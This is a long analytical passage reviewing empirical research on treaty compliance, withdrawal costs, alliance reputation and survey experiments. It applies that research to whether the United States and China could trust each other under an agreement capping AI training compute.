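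They objected to the statistics as well. Methods like von Stein's rely on strong assumptions about how unmeasured traits are distributed, and no one can check these against the data. Her equation for signing also included a variable that marks the years after a country has signed. Because this variable predicts signing perfectly, the equation has no correct solution, and it gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

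Simmons and Hopkins then changed one modelling choice at a time. The figures below apply to a country one year past its last restriction, except in the first and last rows.

| Method | Reduction in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple difference between signatories and non-signatories | 50 | – |
| Simmons's original model | 26 | 20 to 32 |
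| Simmons's model with von Stein's treatment of time | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model without the correction for unmeasured traits | 16 | 3 to 31 |
| Von Stein's full model | 13 | −4 to 29 |
| Matching, in the year after signing | 24 | 4 to 43 |

The correction for unmeasured traits lowers the estimate by only 3 or 4 points. The treatment of time matters much more. A country that restricted payments last year will probably restrict them this year, and researchers can allow for that habit in several reasonable ways. These results weaken von Stein's claim that selection explains the gap between her result and Simmons's. They are also a problem for Simmons, whose original estimate falls by more than half when the treatment of time changes. Simmons and Hopkins point out that even the low estimates are substantial. Under those estimates, a country one year past its last restriction has a 0.24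 probability of restricting payments again if it has not signed and 0.11 if it has.

The last row comes from matching, which means pairing each country that signed with a similar one that did not. Simmons and Hopkins followed 66 signatories for six years each, from four years before signing to the year after. They searched 1,634 other six-year periods for partners that had restricted payments equally often beforehand and had seemed about equally likely to sign. To capture a government's will to open its economy, they also compared openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and level of democracy. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a good enough partner. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 18 percentage points in the year of signing and by 24 points in the year after. The estimate for the year of signing was just too uncertain to exclude zero.

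Matching replaces von Stein's assumptions about unmeasured traits with the assumption that no important ones remain, which is the point she disputed. The matched countries were also unusual. In one matched sample, 66 per cent of signatories still restricted payments in the year before they signed, compared with 31 per cent of signatories generally. The IMF seldom let a country sign while it kept restrictions, so this entry requirement may explain some of the drop in restrictions in the year of signing, leaving less to be explained by reputation.

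Both sides accept that signatories already differed from other states before they signed, and that signing had some effect soon afterwards. They disagree about how large the effect was, whether the treaty deserves credit for reforms made before signing, and whether unmeasured conviction explains the rest. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Von Stein found almost no effect from the second year onward, and the matching study stopped one year after signing, so it could not test this finding. Five years later, Simmons (2010) described the methods for handling selection, including those used by both sides, as "highly imperfect" in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*.

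### Who is willing to sign

In *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others?*, Lupu (2016) used treaty commitments to infer states' preferences across many policy areas, much as political scientists use votes to infer the preferences of legislators. Economic factors, especially trade, were the most consistent predictors of these preferences. A long list of memberships may therefore reflect a country's economy more than how reliably it keeps promises.

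In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor tested whether policymakers avoid commitments that their own country may break. Their 95 participants were senior Americans from government, business and interest groups, including former members of Congress, and averaged 22 years of relevant experience. They were significantly less willing to join a hypothetical trade agreement when there was a 50 per cent chance that the United States would later default. Formal penalties for violations did not explain this reluctance, which was present even when the agreement could not be formally enforced. More patient participants seemed more reluctant.

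This supports the idea that some screening happens even when joining requires little of a state. But participants knew from the scenario how likely default was, whereas real leaders can persuade themselves that the risk is small or leave it to a successor. Hafner-Burton and colleagues themselves list promises that governments made with little prospect of keeping them. The United States signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change without a politically workable plan for the emission cuts it required. The European Union joined the WTO while keeping a ban on hormone-treated beef that probably broke the new rules.

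### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is closer to a limit on a military technology than a payments rule is, because most of its members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty's effect. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

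In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year, then comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

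CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most advanced attempt so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. The most important difference between members and non-members is whether they want nuclear weapons, and governments that want them try to hide it. Historians also disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended. So few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a result. However, Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be very influential to reverse their finding.

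The NPT could constrain a country in a way that Article VIII could not. CSIS describes a government that signs sincerely and is later replaced by leaders who want the bomb. The new leaders inherit a treaty they would not have signed, along with international inspectors in their nuclear plants. If they expel the inspectors, they reveal their plans to powerful countries that may respond with sanctions or force. Such a treaty can restrain a government that does not want to comply, provided that the inspectors are already there and someone is prepared to act.

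### Treaty effects across fields

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two members and statistically combined the 82 of higher quality. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, but those on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime affairs had no measurable effect on average.

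The title of their summary overstates the evidence on security treaties. Researchers may have failed to measure an effect because there are too few good studies, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, and an average across a field can hide an exception such as the NPT. They also left out agreements between only two countries, which would include a US–China agreement on AI.

Their results on treaty design are more useful to negotiators. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than those without. Procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues against Chayes and Chayes, who relied heavily on transparency. An AI agreement would still need inspectors, since states can't punish a violation they haven't found. Downs and colleagues borrow the strategist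 Fred Iklé's point that detection matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

Selection may affect this comparison too, because governments probably accept penalties more readily in treaties they expect to keep. Some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may therefore come from the kind of government that agrees to it. Treaties also had larger effects when researchers measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself changes how governments behave, but the same pattern would appear if governments were already changing course when they signed, as the IMF's members were.

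Of the treaties studied, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results. The underlying studies associated it with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman think that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will suffer little for violations. Such signatures can mislead other countries.

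Poirier told Nautilus that agreements with fewer than about five members also appeared to have more impact than those with hundreds, perhaps because small groups are already like-minded or hold each other to account more closely. The United States and China would form a small group, but they are not very like-minded.

Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2025) studied treaties and conflicts between 1850 and 2014. To separate the influence of treaties from each country's own wish for peace, they used worldwide surges in treaty-making, which affect some countries more than others. The surges protected small countries from wars with greater powers, but this is little evidence about two powers of similar strength. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* examines two-country agreements on defence cooperation, such as joint exercises and the sharing of secrets. These agreements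 produced more cooperation when both countries had extensive ties to the same third parties, apparently because their policies had converged. The United States and China share few close defence partners, so on this evidence an AI agreement between them would start at a disadvantage.

### What a signature on an AI agreement would reveal

When an American or Chinese diplomat points to a good record of keeping treaties, the other side should ask how hard those promises were to keep. Both countries belong to the NPT, for example, but the treaty recognises them as nuclear powers and sets no date by which they must give up their weapons. Their membership is therefore weak evidence that either would hold back a technology it wanted. The same question applies to a bad record, since a state may have broken more promises because it made ones that were harder to keep.

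Signing an AI agreement would also be weak evidence of sincerity if it required no sacrifice. Suppose that half of the governments that might join a cap on training compute intend to keep it. If joining requires no sacrifice, perhaps 90 per cent of the sincere governments and 80 per cent of the insincere ones sign. The chance that a signatory is sincere is then 0.53, barely above the 0.50 for all potential members. Suppose instead that joining requires a large sacrifice, and that 70 per cent of sincere governments and 10 per cent of insincere ones still sign. The chance that a signatory is sincere is now about 0.88. But three in ten sincere governments stay out, and they make up a quarter of the governments that refuse, so a refusal would not prove bad intent.

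Simmons explains that demanding requirements for joining a treaty can screen governments, while consequences for violating it can constrain them. Ratification is one such requirement. She cites the political scientist Lisa Martin, who found that American presidents tend to use formal treaties for their most valuable agreements and argued that the difficulty of ratification reassures other countries. Beijing could learn something about American intentions if an AI treaty won the two-thirds vote it would need in the Senate. Washington would learn less from ratification in China, because the legislature there does not reject what the leadership has decided.

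Negotiators would therefore need conditions that are hard to accept in both systems, and harder for a government that plans to cheat. A large entry fee would not work, because a government that expected cheating to bring a permanent lead in AI would gladly pay it. Requiring governments to declare every large data centre and admit foreign visitors before the agreement takes effect would reveal more about their intentions. Any government would lose some secrecy, but one that planned to cheat would also lose places to hide a training run.

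The IMF's practice suggests also requiring good conduct before membership. Each government could keep its developers below the planned cap for a year, under inspection, before receiving any benefits from the agreement. This would test a government's intentions only if some of its developers would otherwise have exceeded the cap that year. If none would have, an insincere government would pass as easily as a sincere one.

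Even a demanding test shows only what a government intends when it joins. Von Stein concluded that a country's legal commitment to Article VIII did little to hold it if the conditions that led it to accept changed. For an AI agreement, such a change could come within months, if a technical advance made cheating more valuable or voters elected a president who had opposed the deal. Compliance would then depend on what the government in power stood to lose by breaking the agreement.

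## Statistics on what a breach costs afterwards

A government tempted to break an AI agreement has to guess whether other states would then refuse to make further agreements with it or demand stricter terms. Political scientists have looked for both reactions in the United Nations' register of treaties and in historical data on military alliances. These sources record public acts, so researchers know much more about withdrawals and abandoned allies than about secret cheating.

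### When a state leaves a treaty

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines what happens when one state leaves a treaty and the others stay in it. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified these treaties 74,255 times but withdrew alone only 572 times. One withdrawal often encourages others, and governments may adjust to the later ones before they happen, so Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

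To measure cooperation with the leaver, Schmidt counted how many of the leaver's existing treaties each other state ratified in a given year. In 1975, for example, Canada scored four towards the United States because it ratified four treaties to which the United States already belonged.

A lower count after a withdrawal could simply reflect states everywhere ratifying fewer treaties at the time. Schmidt therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among the treaty's remaining members with the change among states that never joined it. Suppose members averaged 1.5 such ratifications before the withdrawal and 0.5 afterwards, while non-members went from 1 to 0.5. The members' average fell by 1 and the non-members' by 0.5, so the estimated effect of the withdrawal is the difference, a loss of 0.5 ratifications per member.

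This comparison is fair only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the withdrawal. Schmidt therefore matched each member with non-members that had resembled it over the four years before the withdrawal, using measures that included trade and shared treaties with the withdrawing state, level of democracy and national power.

Schmidt found that in the seven years after a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it, relative to non-members. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and reached 9.8 per cent after four. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, the seven-year figure means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Ten years after the withdrawal, members were still ratifying fewer agreements with the state than before.

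The fall might be due to relations that had soured before the state left, rather than to the withdrawal itself. Schmidt tested this by treating each withdrawal as if it had happened two years earlier. If members had already been pulling back, a decline would have appeared after the false date too, but none did in the main analysis. The leaver's own retreat from treaty-making cannot explain the fall either, because the count includes only treaties the leaver had already ratified.

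Ratifications are an imprecise measure of willingness to cooperate. Many of these treaties have dozens of members, so a government that ratifies one is hardly choosing the leaver as its partner. The data also omit anything a government refuses the leaver in private talks. An 8 per cent fall in ratifications could therefore accompany a much larger loss of goodwill in direct negotiations, or no loss.

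The estimate also comes only from governments that withdrew. Governments that expected to lose a lot by leaving presumably stayed, so those that left probably lost less than the others would have. Schmidt's figure may therefore understate what a typical member would lose by withdrawing.

### Which withdrawals cost most

Schmidt expected the consequences for a state that leaves a treaty to depend on who is harmed by its exit. When a state leaves a trade or security agreement, particular partners lose markets or protection. The harm from leaving an environmental treaty is spread across the world, and leaving a human rights treaty does little direct harm to other countries.

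After a state withdrew from an agreement, whether on economics and security or on human rights and the environment, other members became less willing to join it in treaties on similar subjects. But only withdrawals from economic and security agreements clearly reduced cooperation on the other group of subjects too. This wider effect was smaller when Schmidt excluded treaties that the UN lists under both groups.

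Only nine of the 222 withdrawals were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones, so the spillover result mostly reflects economic treaties. Treating it as a measurement of what happens after a state leaves an arms agreement would be unwise.

Prominent withdrawals also did more damage. Members reacted more strongly when the withdrawing state was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organisation. A cap on training compute would affect both commerce and security, and a withdrawal by the United States or China would be prominent. Schmidt's evidence suggests it would do more damage than the average withdrawal, though nobody can say how much more.

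Other research suggests that strong states can also gain by leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals from international organisations do not generally cause an organisation to collapse, although losing a founding member can hasten its end. When an economically powerful member left, the organisation seemed more likely to survive, often because it reformed or the member came back. A powerful government might conclude that leaving is a good way to get the rules changed.

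Schmidt found a less encouraging result in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (2024). After a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members reformed it more often, but similar treaties with comparable memberships were reformed less often. The decrease outweighed the increase, which Schmidt attributes to damaged relations between the departing state and the other members. A state might therefore win better terms in one agreement but find it harder to improve several others.

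### Damaged relations or a general reputation

Schmidt found no significant change in how non-members behaved after a withdrawal. The simplest theory of reputation predicts that every government would become more cautious, because a withdrawal is evidence that the leaver's promises are less reliable, and non-members can read about it as easily as members can.

Schmidt found a greater difference between members and non-members for large, prominent treaties than for small ones that attract little attention. If the difference had arisen because non-members had not heard the news, it should have been greatest for the small treaties.

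Schmidt's explanation is that withdrawal damages the leaver's relations with the remaining members. They see it as the rejection of a shared obligation, and they suffer most of the practical harm. They also tend to defend the treaty in public, which draws them further into the dispute. When the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging if the American decision made the deal hard to continue.

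Schmidt also studied France's break with NATO in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle withdrew from an agreement on allied forces and told American troops to leave the country. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials not to recriminate or retaliate, but they were still angry. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked de Gaulle whether the order included the dead Americans in military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials then sought extra concessions from France in negotiations, even though this endangered military cooperation.

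Western-aligned countries outside NATO said little, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. The Soviet Union had an interest in dividing NATO, so its offer is weak evidence that it still considered France reliable. Compared with non-members, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France from 1966, but the number had returned to its earlier relative level by 1972, after de Gaulle's death.

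The French recovery seems to have been unusual. Across all the cases, Schmidt found that withdrawal had much the same effect whether or not the withdrawing country's leadership changed. If that is right, an American president cannot expect other countries to forget a predecessor's withdrawals just because voters chose someone new.

Schmidt's results are evidence against the idea that a state has the same reputation with every government, but they do not rule out reputation altogether. Downs and Jones had argued that a breach partly shows how much the offender values a particular partner. Members of an abandoned treaty may conclude, without resentment, that the state that left does not value its ties with them, while non-members learn nothing about their own ties with that state. Both hurt feelings and this narrower kind of reputation would produce the pattern Schmidt found.

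The finding about non-members is also less certain than the gap between members and non-members, because Schmidt had no third group to compare the non-members with. If treaty-making was generally rising, non-members could have lost a little trust even though their behaviour stayed steady.

The United States and China have each directly experienced only some of the broken commitments that people cite against the other. China belonged to the Paris agreement and the Iran deal when the United States left them, but it was never a party to the ABM Treaty or the INF Treaty. On Schmidt's evidence, the Paris and Iran withdrawals should have harmed China's willingness to work with the United States more than the other two did. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, the ABM withdrawal is the better guide to how the United States would treat an AI cap, because the pressures would be similar. These conclusions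 are compatible, since a government may resent one withdrawal most and learn more from another.

The United States' strongest first-hand complaint concerns the 2015 pledge on trade secrets, because China made that promise to it directly. But Schmidt's data cannot show how Americans would react to an alleged secret breach of a political pledge. The UN register records formal withdrawals, nearly all of which followed the treaty's rules on notice, but not cases where a state stopped complying and stayed in the treaty.

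### States that fail their allies

Military alliances provide evidence closer to national security. Promising to fight beside another state is one of the most demanding commitments a government can make, and a partner that relies on the promise may spend less on its own defence.

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, noted that earlier researchers had found little evidence that reputation affects the outcome of crises, and studied alliances instead. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, report his main result that states which had honoured past alliances were more likely to find new partners. Gibler treated reputation as belonging to the leader in office, so a new leader began with a clean record. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, objected that he had not modelled how power and democracy might alter reputation's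 influence.

Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, assumed that governments consider a possible ally's record along with their own immediate needs. They found that states with a reputation for upholding alliances were significantly more likely to enter new ones. Unlike Gibler, they treated reputation as belonging to the state, because they thought it unlikely that governments discard what they know about a country whenever its administration changes. They did allow the effect of a violation to fade with time.

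In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a breach in hard times did less damage to a state's reputation than one in easy times. LeVeck and Narang (2017) tested this idea on alliances in *How International Reputation Matters*. They defined hard times as periods when many states were defaulting on their allies at the same time. States that had broken an alliance in hard times were more likely to gain new allies than states that had broken one in easy times.

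The definition partly addresses Brewster's complaint that the theory is hard to test, because LeVeck and Narang set a rule in advance. They gave each offender a score, with higher scores meaning a worse reputation. In the supplement to their article, Malta scores 81 for a violation in 1987 and Mali scores 6 for one in 1960, though each country had only one violation and a simple count would rank them equally.

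The simple count was also a poor predictor. Once LeVeck and Narang controlled for how recently a state had gained an ally, they could no longer distinguish the count's effect from chance, while the weighted score still predicted which states would gain new allies. In a smaller sample, however, they could no longer distinguish the weighted score's effect from chance when they also controlled for security threats and the time since the last violation. A score based on the leader's record predicted new alliances in that sample, so these data do not settle whether reputation belongs to leaders or to states.

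After a violation, a state's chance of gaining a new ally fell at once and then recovered slowly, rising for about 15 years. An AI cap written in 2027 might be obsolete well before 2042, so a breach could damage a state's reputation for longer than the agreement would have lasted.

"Violations" in these alliance data include cases in which a state declared an alliance over or broke off diplomatic relations with its ally, so not every violation is a breach in the strict sense. The United States has one recorded violation, in 1980, which is probably the end of its defence treaty with Taiwan, although it had given the year's notice that the treaty required. China is not on the list of violators, but it has had few formal allies. We could therefore learn little from simply comparing the two records about which country would be more likely to keep an AI agreement.

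The data give little support to the idea that unreliable great powers run out of partners. The Soviet Union had five violations on its record by 1945, yet in both 1967 and 1970 it held 12 bilateral alliances, more than any other state held in any year from 1919 to 2001. Several of its allies were countries it dominated, so they may not have chosen it for its reliability.

### Stricter terms for unreliable partners

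If states keep making agreements with partners they distrust, they may protect themselves through the terms. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, looked for such protection in alliances between two countries from 1919 to 2001. She considered three ways of making an ally more dependable, each of which has a cost:

- Issue linkage places another subject, such as trade, in the same bargain, so that a state that abandons its ally also puts those benefits at risk.
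- Military institutions, such as joint commands or regular planning between the two armies, tie the partners together before any war begins.
- Precise conditions state exactly when the duty to help applies, leaving less room for a reluctant ally to argue that it does not.

Mattes expected to find these provisions where at least one member had violated an alliance before and the members were of similar strength. Partners of similar strength depend on each other, so both worry about being let down. A major power allied with a weak state can manage without its ally's help, so it needs guarantees less. The weak state has good reason to worry but lacks the bargaining power to demand much.

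The results mostly supported her. Among partners of similar strength, alliances with an unreliable member more often contained issue linkage and deeper military institutions.

Allies also fear being dragged into a partner's war. Leppo argues in *Crafting Commitment* that states manage this risk, and the risk of abandonment, by adjusting how precisely they define their obligations and how closely they integrate their militaries. A long list of conditions lowers the risk of being dragged into a war, but it may also give an unreliable ally more excuses to stay at home. Precision doesn't have this drawback in a cap on AI development, because nobody needs to invoke the cap in an emergency, and the parties gain by knowing exactly what it forbids.

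Mattes's finding is the most directly relevant in the alliance literature to a US–China agreement. It concerns agreements between two states, and the United States and China are close enough in power that each can make demands but not dictate terms. On this evidence, a partner's bad record is a reason to ask for more protection, and past governments have often obtained it.

Her data, however, include only alliances that states formed. They omit governments that must have asked for strong guarantees, been refused, and signed no treaty. The results also show only which provisions wary governments chose, not whether those provisions worked, and the governments might have chosen badly.

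### Spreading the risk

Narang and LeVeck compared a state's alliances to an investor's portfolio. An investor who owns a single risky bond may lose everything if the borrower defaults, while one who owns many bonds can absorb a few defaults. Likewise, a government that distrusts an ally can bring that ally into a larger group or sign up more allies.

One study counted 71 violations of bilateral alliances between 1919 and 1989, then looked at 602 cases in which a state gained an alliance. For each past violation by the state, the new alliance was about 4 per cent more likely to be multilateral rather than bilateral. The relationship held after controlling for power, democracy and recent military disputes, but a state's record explained only a small part of the choice.

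Multilateral alliances also tended to combine states whose past breaches did not coincide. Ten allies provide little safety if one regional crisis would make them all break their commitments. Within these alliances, the less reliable members were usually the stronger ones. Narang and LeVeck infer that a state will accept a risky ally if it brings enough military power, much as investors accept risky bonds that pay high interest. But powerful states also tend to have more alliances, and so more chances to break one, which could produce the same pattern.

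The evidence that states with unreliable allies form additional alliances is weaker. A state had about 5 per cent more bilateral alliances if its least reliable ally had one more violation on its record. Narang and LeVeck read this as hedging, but they caution that the causation could be reversed, because a state with many allies is more likely to have at least one with a bad record.

Adding members to an alliance can reduce one risk while increasing others, partly because every new ally brings new quarrels. NATO, for example, admitted Eastern European countries only after several rounds of adding Western European ones that its members considered more dependable. Even then, critics worried that the alliance would become too large to make decisions.

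### From promises of help to promises of restraint

When war breaks out, everyone can see whether an ally gives the help it promised. A government that has promised to hold back under an AI cap can try to train a forbidden model in secret. The alliance studies therefore show how states respond to violations they know about. If a rival had only a one in four chance of discovering a secret training run, the expected damage to the cheater's reputation would be a quarter of what these studies suggest.

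An ally that stays out of a war has shown that it is weak or does not care enough, but a state that cheats on an AI cap may have gained power over its partner. Blandford expects rivals to respond to such cheating by building up their own forces and forming alliances. None of these statistical studies measures those responses. Schmidt counted ratifications and the alliance researchers counted alliances, so a breach that led to only a small loss of either could still provoke a large military response.

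Fear can also make an agreement more attractive. A state looking for an ally can usually replace an unreliable candidate with another country, but a state that wants to limit Chinese or American AI has to deal with China or the United States. Refusing future agreements is a weak threat between those two because each would lose the only partner that could give it what it wants.

For the same reason, neither country can spread its risk as an investor would. Suppose each partner independently keeps its word with probability 0.7. Adding partners makes a state safer if it needs only one of them to come to its aid, but less safe if it needs all of them to respect a cap, since each new partner is another that could break it.

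| Number of partners | Chance that at least one helps | Chance that all show restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.17 |

If either China or the United States broke a cap on training compute, the other would have to rely on its own ability to notice and respond, because restraint by Britain or Japan would not make up for the breach.

Warnings about AI incidents are different, because a warning is a form of help. If China failed to warn the United States about an AI agent that was attacking foreign networks, another country might still do so. Having more partners would raise the chance of a timely warning, and an unreliable partner would do little harm as long as nobody depended on it alone. The portfolio logic therefore applies to the modest agreements described earlier, but not to those that would limit development.

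Schmidt's results suggest one reason to let other countries join a cap. If only fellow members react to a withdrawal, a state that left a purely US–China treaty would damage its relations with just one country, which would probably retaliate anyway. A country with few AI chips, such as Kenya, could hardly break the cap, so its membership would add almost no risk, but it would have its own stake in the treaty if the United States or China withdrew. If each such member reacted as members have on average to past withdrawals, it would ratify about 8 per cent fewer agreements with the state that left. That might sway a government that was nearly undecided, but not one that expected to gain a lasting lead in AI.

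## Experiments on how people judge states that break their word

Experiments avoid the selection problem in studies of real treaties because the researcher randomly assigns the record each participant sees. Half the participants might read that a country broke its last agreement and half that it kept it, with the rest of the description unchanged. If the groups judge the country differently by more than chance would explain, the record caused the difference. The weakness is that most participants are ordinary citizens who spend a few minutes on an imaginary case and lose nothing by misjudging it.

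### The leader's record and the country's

Studies of alliances reached conflicting conclusions about whether a new leader inherits the state's record. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth examined this question in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* with 1,804 Americans, recruited in August 2014 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Each participant read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied four facts: whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether its present leader or a predecessor was in charge at the time, how much control A's leader had over foreign policy, and how A's military power compared with B's. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down in the new dispute.

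Participants who read that state A had stood firm before put the chance that it would do so again at 80 per cent on average. Those who read that it had backed down put the chance that it would stand firm this time at 35 per cent. The gap was about the same whether A was stronger or weaker than state B.

When A's leader had complete control over foreign policy, a record of standing firm raised the estimate by 51 percentage points if that leader had built the record, and by 28 points if a predecessor had. Replacing a powerful leader therefore removed 23 points, a little under half of the reputation, and the country kept the rest. Replacing a leader who had very little control removed only 16 points.

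In February 2015 Renshon and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants and a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran. They expected this to be a harder test of their theory, since Americans already had opinions about Iran. Past firmness still raised the estimate from 32 to 66 per cent. The part of the increase that depended on the leader was smaller, at 11 points for an influential leader and 5 for a weak one.

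Both experiments measured a reputation for resolve, meaning willingness to stand firm under pressure, which can conflict with a reputation for keeping promises. For example, a government that trained a forbidden AI model and then defied sanctions would look more resolute but less reliable. The sizes of these effects may therefore not apply to broken agreements. The split between leader and country is more likely to apply, because observers judging either resolve or reliability ask who made the decision and whether that person is still in charge.

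Renshon and colleagues expect officials to draw such distinctions more sharply than the public, because officials know more and have more practice. They concede that the opposite is possible, since an expert who knows a lot about Iran may give its past behaviour less weight. Hafner-Burton and colleagues' study of 95 senior Americans cannot settle this, because the participants considered whether their own country would default, not how to treat a foreign country that had defaulted.

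### What a new leader inherits

If a state's reputation belongs partly to its leader, a change of government can repair a bad record but can also make a good one less useful. Suppose Chinese officials think the current American president has a 90% chance of keeping an AI cap for a full term, and an unknown successor has a 60% chance. If the president has a 50% chance of being replaced, the chance that the cap is kept next term is 75%. If the officials instead give the current president only a 30% chance, the same prospect of replacement raises the figure for next term to 45%.

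The theory behind these experiments is that reputations attach to whoever has the most influence over a decision. Renshon and colleagues therefore expect foreigners to judge an autocrat more personally than a leader constrained by institutions, and a democracy's leader more personally on national security, where the leader has more discretion, than on monetary policy. If successive leaders think alike, however, observers are right to judge the new leader by the old one's record. Americans could therefore learn a lot about Xi's successor from Xi's conduct if the Communist Party chose someone with similar views, and much less if it did not.

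New leaders partly inherit their state's reputation. In a survey experiment described in *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, the state's existing reputation affected how participants judged a new leader's resolve. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* reports a similar pattern in historical disputes. Countries that gave in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to face another challenge, and the effect outlasted the leader who had given in.

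Foreigners may also blame the political system that produces the leaders. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) ran an experiment in several countries on how American domestic politics affects the credibility of American nuclear commitments. Sukin reported in *Foreign Policy* that foreign audiences respond to political polarisation in the United States as well as to the individual president. This supports Brewster's point that one new president may not be enough to repair a country's reputation, and fits Schmidt's finding that a change of leader made little difference after a withdrawal.

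A promise that depends on one leader's word is most at risk when that leader leaves office. Inkstick's *The Leftovers* discusses research by Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford on what they call the turnover trap, in which foreign adversaries do not know what a new leader intends. Unlike a less formal agreement, a treaty at least has the force of law whoever is president.

### Reputation games played for money

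Survey participants face no consequences for what they say about Country A. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) paid people according to how well they played, and most earned between $18 and $30 for less than an hour at a Princeton laboratory.

In the game, a defender meets four or eight entrants, one after another. Each entrant decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. A third of the defenders are "committed", meaning they earn more by fighting. The others earn 160 points if they give way, 70 if they fight, and 300 if the entrant stays out. Entrants don't know which type they face, but they can see how the defender answered earlier challenges.

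An uncommitted defender who fights gives up 90 points at once but gains 140 for each later entrant who stays out as a result, so a bluff that deters even one entrant more than makes up for the loss. Players understood that the future mattered. When Tingley and Walter ran the game with only one round, uncommitted defenders fought just 8 per cent of the time, far less than in the repeated game.

Reputations also influenced entrants once defenders had built them. Entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge, and by the third round a defender who had never backed down usually deterred them. But more than 80 per cent of the first entrants in the four-entrant game challenged, compared with the mathematical model's prediction of about 36 per cent, and most uncommitted defenders gave way to them. Some defenders explained afterwards that they had picked whichever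 option gave them 160 points.

Similarly, a new AI agreement would start with no record of how either side responds to a violation. If governments behave like these players, they will be most tempted to violate the agreement in its first years, when the other side is also least likely to respond.

Two other results fit the standard theory poorly. Defenders were no keener to build a reputation when they faced eight entrants instead of four, and many kept fighting until the second-to-last round, longer than the model predicted. Their persistence is mildly reassuring about agreements with a known end date, since strict reasoning backwards from the last year implies that both sides would cheat from the start.

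Tingley and Walter warn that the behavior of students in a laboratory is poor evidence of what heads of state will do, and that their results mainly test the theory. They also studied toughness, whereas a cap on training compute is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. They note that in one earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, concern for reputation explained relatively little of how people played. Another found somewhat more support for the theory. No player in any of these games could win so much in one round that later rounds stopped mattering.

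### Whether citizens punish their own government

A government might also keep an agreement because its own voters would punish it for breaking one. Political scientists call this loss of support an audience cost. Several experiments seemed to find such a cost. In one, by Michael Tomz, Americans were about 16 per cent more likely to disapprove of a president who threatened to defend a country and then did nothing than of one who had stayed out of the crisis.

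Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, pointed out that people might dislike what the president did and not care that it contradicted an earlier statement. A hawk would be angry that the president sent no troops, and a dove would be angry about the threat. To separate dislike of the policy from dislike of the inconsistency, he told about 3,500 Americans that a president had restricted imports of European metal brackets to protect jobs at an American manufacturer. Some participants read no argument against the restrictions, while others read that the restrictions violated trade agreements and that Europe would sue.

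Approval of the president was 68.8 per cent among people who read no counter-argument and 58.0 per cent, still a majority, among those who learned of the violation. Nearly all of this fall came from people with no opinion on trade. Those who favoured or opposed free trade reacted much less, because they already had a reason to like or dislike the policy. In a follow-up experiment, the risk of foreign retaliation and respect for the law affected opinion more than the inconsistency did.

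Opinion about real treaties follows the same pattern. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. After Trump announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave it, a university laboratory surveyed 1,026 Americans and randomly showed each one an argument for leaving, an argument against, both or neither. Riehl found in *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* that views of the treaty split by party, as they had over three earlier withdrawals, although Inkstick had described treaties as safer than informal deals.

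| Agreement | Republicans who supported leaving | Democrats who opposed leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris climate agreement | 67% | 80% |
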